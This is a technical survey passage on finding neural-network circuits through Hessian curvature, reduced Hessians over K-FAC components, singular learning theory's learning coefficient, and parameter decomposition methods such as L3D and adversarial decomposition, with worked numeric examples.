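For someone studying circuits, the answer (0.333, 0.167) is less useful than the off-diagonal 2 that helped produce it. A reduced Hessian keeps such numbers. Let the columns of U be k directions in parameter space, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. The reduced Hessian is the k × k matrix

M = UᵀHU

whose entry for directions a and b is uₐᵀHu_b. Computing it takes one Hessian-vector product per direction. After each product Hu_b, one takes its dot product with all k directions, which fills column b, and then discards it.

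The result is exact for any change to the weights that combines the chosen directions. In the three-weight network, whose Hessian has rows (4, 6, 3), (6, 4, 3) and (3, 3, 1), choosing the first and third weights gives M with rows (4, 3) and (3, 1). M includes the interaction between the first and third layers but contains nothing about the second.

Kiselev and Grabovoy (2026), in *Curvature-Aligned Probing for Local Loss-Landscape Stabilization*, also work in such a subspace, but to study how the loss near the trained weights changes when the training set grows by one sequence. For a transformer with 107 million parameters, they found the Hessian's 45 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and reduced the difference between the old and new Hessians to a 45 × 45 matrix. Finding the eigenvectors took 17.5 seconds. Computing one gradient and assembling the matrix, which required 45 products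 with each Hessian, took another 1.8 seconds.

They report that small random changes within the subspace reproduce the mean squared change in loss from small random changes to all the weights, but that the two measurements diverge for larger changes. The agreement may be only weak evidence about the eigenvectors, because both measurements include the same constant, the squared change in loss at the unaltered weights. If this constant dominates for small changes, almost any subspace would give the same agreement.

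The top eigenvectors would also be the wrong directions for mapping interactions, because the Hessian is diagonal in the basis of its own eigenvectors and M would contain only eigenvalues and zeros. Kiselev and Grabovoy avoid this because they reduce the difference between two Hessians. Mapping how parts of a network interact requires directions that each describe a separate part.

### K-FAC components as the parts

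A researcher could use K-FAC to find candidate components and exact products to measure how they interact, including across layers. Finding the candidates takes little compute because each K-FAC component vuᵀ belongs to a single weight matrix.

Suppose k = 1,000 and the model has 7 billion parameters. Computing each product from a difference of gradients takes two gradient passes, so the whole matrix takes 2,000 passes over the chosen text. For a million tokens, that is as much gradient computation as training on 2 billion tokens, or 0.05% of the 4 trillion used to pre-train OLMo-2 7B. Granziol and Juarev timed one product for a 7-billion-parameter model at 24 seconds on a small subsample of text. At that speed, 1,000 products would take 6.7 hours.

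The components and the reduced matrix fit easily in memory. A component of one of Llama 2 7B's feed-forward matrices consists of two vectors with 15,104 numbers in total, so a thousand components take up about 60 MB in float32, compared with 28 TB for a thousand arbitrary directions in the same model. The reduced matrix has a million entries and takes up 4 MB.

The symmetry of the true M also provides a check on numerical accuracy. The entries for components (a, b) and (b, a) should be equal, but they are computed from separate products, so any difference between them is numerical error. Errors that affect both entries equally would go unnoticed.

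The entries have a direct meaning for an edit that deletes components, like that of Merullo and colleagues. If components a and b have coefficients cₐ and c_b in the weights, then to second order, deleting both changes the loss by

cₐc_bMₐb

more than the sum of the two separate changes. A negative value would mean that the second deletion does less harm once the first has happened, as one would expect if reciting a passage needs both components. Deletions can be too large for a second-order estimate, so the largest predicted interactions would need checking by actual deletion. Testing all 499,500 pairs that way would take about half a million evaluations of the loss. If a gradient pass costs as much as three evaluations, the reduced Hessian is about 80 times cheaper.

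Koroko and colleagues came close to this construction. Their matrix UᵀFU is a reduced Fisher matrix that uses one K-FAC eigenvector per layer. But they chose the flattest direction in each layer, used the matrix only to correct updates and did not examine its entries. No one has tested whether a larger version would reveal circuits in a language model.

The choice of curvature matrix would matter as much as the choice of components. The Hessian of a chosen logit can distinguish the serial network from the parallel one, which the GGN cannot, and it requires the same number of matrix-vector products. However, its entries, like the GGN's, are not specific to composition.

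The main weakness is that the matrix is exact only for the selected components. A thousand components is a tiny fraction of the 45 million in a single feed-forward matrix of Llama 2 7B, and a circuit with one part outside the selection would look incomplete or not appear at all. Selecting by average curvature would tend to miss circuits that few texts use and reliable circuits whose attention has saturated. A safer first test would use a circuit that researchers have already located by other means. They could select components from its heads and from unrelated heads in the same layers, then check whether the known partners stand out from the rest.

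## Whether eigenvectors of the full Hessian would be circuits

A reduced Hessian covers only directions that someone has already chosen. The eigenvectors of the full Hessian don't depend on such a choice, and each can span any number of layers because the full Hessian includes every cross-layer block. Lanczos iteration can find only a few of these eigenvectors in a large model. A researcher who had them all could reasonably expect to learn which directions the network uses, but individual eigenvectors would often be mixtures of circuits.

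### Three kinds of unused freedom

The rescaling symmetry lets the weights of any transformer change without affecting its output. Bushnaq and colleagues describe three other ways this can happen, which depend on what the network has learned.

A layer's activations may be linearly dependent. Suppose two neurons always have equal activations, and a neuron in the next layer has weights 3 and 1 on them. Any other pair of weights that sums to 4, such as 4 and 0, would have the same effect. Each neuron in the next layer has its own pair of weights that can change in this way without affecting its output, so if that layer has 4,096 neurons, this one dependence gives the Hessian 4,096 eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero.

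The gradients passed back to a layer may also be linearly dependent. If the later layers respond only to the sum of two of its outputs, raising a weight into one output and lowering the matching weight into the other by the same amount has no effect. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that some of these directions in weight space are flat only to second order.

Finally, two ReLU neurons may switch on and off together on all the data, in which case the pair behaves like part of a linear layer. Suppose their activations are h₁ and h₂, and the next layer computes h₁ + 2h₂. Adding half of the first neuron's incoming weights to the second's turns h₂ into h₂ + 0.5h₁, and weights of 0 and 2 in the next layer then give the original result. Similarly, two attention heads in one layer that always attend to the same positions can exchange parts of what they copy. With 64-dimensional heads, this gives 8,192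 free directions.

Linear dependence among activations or gradients creates free directions within a single weight matrix, which appear in K-FAC as zero eigenvalues of its factors A and G. Neurons that switch together create free directions that require changing two matrices at once. A block-diagonal approximation misses these, as it misses the rescaling symmetry, so including cross-layer blocks would help to find them.

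### Why removing it might expose structure

Two of the examples used the freedom to set a weight to zero, which removed a connection. Bushnaq and colleagues show more generally that, in feed-forward ReLU networks, new coordinates can be chosen for each layer so that every degree of freedom from dependent activations or synchronized neurons removes at least one connection between adjacent layers. The remaining network should be easier to divide into parts.

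Bushnaq and colleagues also give a heuristic reason to expect separable parts. Suppose the loss is w₁²w₂² and both weights are zero. Either weight can change without raising the loss if the other stays at zero, but changing both raises it. This interference could not happen if the weights belonged to separate modules. Networks made of weakly interacting modules should therefore have more freedom to change their weights without raising the loss, other things being equal. Singular learning theory, a statistical theory of models with redundant parameters, predicts that learning favours solutions with more of this freedom. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that modular solutions might be rare or have other disadvantages.

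If circuits are such modules, one could look for them by dividing the network into groups with weak connections between them. Their rough calculation suggests dividing each connection's strength by the smallest strength that matters, then adding the logarithms of the results. If the smallest strength that matters is 0.01, two independent connections of strength 0.1 count as much as one of strength 1.

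These arguments are about which directions a network uses and which it doesn't. The eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero together span the unused directions, at least to second order. The arguments don't imply that each remaining eigenvector is one circuit.

Bushnaq and colleagues make the idea practical by using K-FAC's assumptions. This gives the "interaction basis", a change of coordinates within each layer that drops the layer's unused directions.

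*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tested a version that aligns each layer's coordinates with the directions that most affect the next layer. The method isolated relevant features in a small transformer that does modular addition and in an image classifier. In GPT-2 small and a 1-million-parameter model of children's stories, the connections stayed fairly dense and the features were no easier to interpret than principal components. The method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, which may be wrong for language models. It also uses no cross-layer block of the Hessian, so its failure on the language models is not evidence about the full matrix.

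### Mechanisms that share weights

Eigenvectors of the Hessian with different eigenvalues are always perpendicular, but mechanisms that share weights need not be. Suppose a network has two outputs, w₁ and 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂, and the loss is half the squared error on each. The mechanism behind the first output is the direction (1, 0), and the mechanism behind the second is (0.6, 0.8). The Hessian has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64).

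The Hessian has eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4, with eigenvectors (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89). The first points along the sum of the two mechanisms and the second along their difference. Neither eigenvector is a mechanism, even though every entry of the Hessian is exact, including the off-diagonal ones.

### Equal eigenvalues

Perpendicular mechanisms can still be impossible to identify if they have the same curvature. Suppose two mechanisms lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1), and each has a curvature of 1. The Hessian is then the identity matrix, so any pair of perpendicular directions is a valid set of eigenvectors. Bushnaq and colleagues note that the interaction basis has the same ambiguity.

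Exact equality is unlikely in a trained model, but nearly equal eigenvalues cause a similar problem. A sampling error of 0.001 in the off-diagonal entry rotates the eigenvectors by 32 degrees if the two eigenvalues are 1.001 and 1, but by less than a tenth of a degree if they are 2 and 1. Meterez and colleagues measured a 1/i tail for the GGN. With that tail, neighbouring eigenvalues around the 100,000th would differ by only 0.001% on average, so a slightly different sample of text could give quite different eigenvectors.

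### Averaging over different inputs

An eigenvector can also mix two circuits when the Hessian averages over texts that use them separately. Suppose a previous-token head feeds two later heads, one used on prose and one on code. Each head has one weight, and the weights are ordered previous-token, prose, code. On prose the loss curves only along (1, 1, 0), and on code only along (1, 0, 1).

| Text | Nonzero eigenvalues | Eigenvectors (not scaled to length 1) |
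|---|---|---|
| Prose | 2 | (1, 1, 0) |
| Code | 2 | (1, 0, 1) |
| Half of each | 1.5 and 0.5 | (2, 1, 1) and (0, 1, −1) |

On the mixture, the top eigenvector looks like a single circuit with three heads. The next one gives the two later heads opposite signs and leaves out the earlier head that feeds them both. Interpreting each eigenvector separately would lead someone to describe two circuits that do not exist.

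Computing the Hessian on prose or code alone would solve the problem here. But to do the same for an unknown circuit, a researcher would have to know which texts use it before finding it. Averaging does preserve the subspace that the two circuits span, since each circuit is a combination of the two eigenvectors.

### Directions that are flat only to second order

The serial network w₁w₂x has behavioral loss w₁²w₂² when both weights start at zero and x = 1. Every entry of the Hessian is zero at that starting point, so both weights look unused, yet moving both by 1 together raises the loss by 1. A zero eigenvalue therefore doesn't guarantee that moving along its eigenvector leaves the loss unchanged, even if the Hessian is exact.

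A small positive eigenvalue can also understate how much a change in the weights raises the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the loss c²w² + w⁴ with a small c. If c is 0.01, moving w from 0 to 0.1 raises the loss by 0.000101, and the Hessian accounts for only 1% of that increase. Deleting a component of the weights can easily move them far enough for higher-order terms to dominate.

Singular learning theory measures freedom by volume instead. V(ε) is the volume of the region around the trained weights in which the loss rises by less than ε. In simple cases, V shrinks in proportion to ε^λ as ε approaches zero, and λ is the local learning coefficient. A weight with quadratic loss contributes ½ to λ, a weight with quartic loss contributes ¼, and an unused weight contributes nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues use 2λ as the effective number of parameters, which equals the number of nonzero Hessian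 eigenvalues when the loss is a sum of quadratic terms. For the loss w₁²w₂², all the Hessian eigenvalues are zero, but 2λ is 1.

Measuring this volume directly in a large model is impractical, but sampling can estimate λ. The sampler takes gradient steps with added noise and stays near the trained weights. It is designed to visit each setting of the weights with probability proportional to exp(−nL), where L is the rise in loss and n sets how close to the minimum the sampler stays. If V is proportional to ε^λ, the average rise in loss is λ/n, so multiplying the average by n gives λ. For example, the average is 1/(2n) for a single weight with quadratic loss and 1/(4n) for one with quartic loss. Sampling needs only gradients and accounts for the higher-order terms.

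This definition has two drawbacks for a language model. It assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, and because it takes the limit of small ε, it counts only freedom to change the weights without changing the loss at all. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore propose applying it to the behavioral loss and fixing ε at a chosen tolerance. How to choose the tolerance is an open problem.

The learning coefficient is a single number, like the trace, so it does not identify directions. Researchers have used singular learning theory to study how internal structure forms during training, but finding circuits would require breaking the coefficient down by component, for example by varying only the weights of chosen heads and holding the rest fixed. In the w₁²w₂² example, varying either weight alone gives λ = 0 and varying both gives λ = ½. The difference shows an interaction that is missing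 from the Hessian.

### Reconstructing the gradients of single examples

Another approach is to look for directions before averaging over examples. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, present a method called L3D with three steps:

1. Pair each input with a reference, the model's output on another random input. Compute the gradient of the difference between the two outputs with respect to the weights.
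2. Rebuild each gradient from a set of learned low-rank directions, keeping only the largest tenth of the coefficients in each batch.
3. Adjust the directions to reduce the reconstruction error.

The reference is necessary because the difference between an output and itself is at its minimum, where the gradient is zero.

In the example with prose and code, each gradient would point along (1, 1, 0) or (1, 0, 1). If L3D learned these two true circuits, it could rebuild each gradient from one direction, whereas rebuilding it from the eigenvectors (2, 1, 1) and (0, 1, −1) would always take both. Requiring few directions per example therefore favours the circuits, and L3D could learn them even though they aren't perpendicular, because it does not require perpendicular directions.

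Chrisman and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they could predict:

| Task of the network | Directions | What each direction did | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store five features in two dimensions | 5 | Encoded and decoded one feature | 19% |
| Combine ten inputs linearly into ten outputs | 10 | Computed one input's contribution | 6.4% |
| Square each of five inputs, using four hidden layers | 5 | Squared one input | 32% |

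The linear task is the best test of mechanisms that share weights, because several inputs contribute to the same output through the same parameters. The coefficients Chrisman and colleagues recovered from the directions correlated closely with the true ones (r² = 0.92). In the squaring task, each direction spanned several layers. Moving the weights along one direction mostly changed the matching output, even for fairly large moves. The 32% error is partly due to the settings, since keeping a tenth of the coefficients allowed only half a direction per example on average.

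They also applied L3D to a language model with 8 million parameters, using 100 directions. Some directions had recognizable functions, such as predicting "you" after "Thank", but the reconstruction error was 40%. To save memory and time, they decomposed only one attention block. No direction could include a component from another layer, so this experiment could not have found the induction circuit.

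L3D shares a weakness with the Hessian because it also relies on small changes around the trained weights. An induction circuit whose attention has saturated would contribute little to the gradients that L3D reconstructs.

### Components that add up to the weights

Braun and colleagues decompose the weights themselves using attribution-based parameter decomposition, which trains a set of components that each assign a value to every weight in the network. The components must add up to the original weights, and a few of them must be enough to reproduce the network's output on each input. A penalty on the rank of each component's matrices keeps the component simple.

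Unlike a singular value decomposition, this method can find more mechanisms in a matrix than the matrix's rank. In the network that stores five features in two dimensions, the weight matrix has at most two singular components. The method found five components, one per feature, and their directions matched the true ones almost exactly.

Braun and colleagues also found mechanisms that span layers. They trained a network to compute 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, 25 in each of two layers. Most of the learned components computed one function each and used neurons from both layers. More components combined two functions than in a similar network with all its neurons in one layer.

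The rank penalty still favours mechanisms confined to one layer. It adds up the ranks of a component's matrices, so a computation spread over two layers can count as more complex than the same computation in one.

Memory is the larger obstacle. Each component takes up about as much memory as the network, so in the worst case the total grows with the square of the parameter count, as it does for the full Hessian. The method also needed extensive tuning, and Braun and colleagues consider it suitable only for toy models.

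### Rank-one pieces in separate matrices

Later versions save memory by giving up components that span layers. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. These are like K-FAC's components, but they need not be perpendicular and can outnumber the matrix's rows or columns. Training still tests pieces from different matrices together. A piece may be weakened or removed on a given input only if the whole network's output stays nearly the same.

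Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied this approach to a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, trained to do induction. The decomposition used one piece in each query and key matrix and in the first value matrix, and these pieces were active at the positions where the circuit needs them. It used 11 pieces in the second value matrix, probably because one rank-one piece can't carry the identity of a token chosen from 128.

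The two-step circuit was therefore recoverable even though no piece spanned two matrices. But Christensen and Smith knew in advance which circuit to expect, and when they kept only the important pieces, the first layer's attention pattern did not closely match the original.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) scaled the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal does the most damage, then trains the decomposition to withstand that removal. Testing combinations matters because two pieces can cancel each other. Removing both might leave the output unchanged while removing only one would alter it, so the method should count both as important.

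The decomposition allowed 38,912 pieces across 24 attention and feed-forward matrices, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, 205 were important at each token position. Individual pieces in the attention matrices often spanned several heads, capturing interactions that a head-by-head analysis would split up.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues relate pieces in different matrices by drawing attribution graphs, which estimate how much one piece influences another on a particular input. They used these graphs to trace the choice of a gendered pronoun and the closing of a bracket. They also developed a method for clustering pieces into larger components, which could span layers, but rarely used it because the individual pieces were usually interpretable.

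The decomposition is still only partly faithful. The original model's loss was 2.71, and keeping only the pieces with nonzero importance raised it to 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12% of its training. When the search for damaging combinations ran for 160 steps instead of 20, the divergence from the original model's predictions rose from 0.83 to 25. Such a large increase suggests that some combinations of "unimportant" pieces matter a great deal, although *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that complete robustness would not be desirable.

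| Method | Can one direction span layers? | Do interactions between layers affect the directions? | Largest language model decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-FAC | No | No | 7 billion parameters, six matrices edited |
| L3D | Yes, in toy models | Yes, in toy models | 8 million parameters, one attention block |
| Attribution-based decomposition | Yes | Yes | None |
| Adversarial decomposition | Only after clustering | Yes | 67 million parameters, 24 matrices |

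K-FAC is therefore not the only method that works one matrix at a time, and memory is a main reason the others do so too. The important difference is whether interactions between matrices affect the result. K-FAC sets these interactions to zero before computing eigenvectors. Adversarial decomposition confines each piece to one matrix but evaluates it by what happens when pieces in other matrices also change.

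Its pieces would also be natural directions for a reduced Hessian, which would give the interaction between each pair even if the pieces aren't perpendicular. With 10,000 pieces, the reduced matrix would occupy 0.4 GB in float32, and computing it would take 10,000 Hessian-vector products on a model of only 67 million parameters. Comparing the matrix's largest cross-layer entries with the attribution graphs would test whether curvature links the same pieces as the graphs do.
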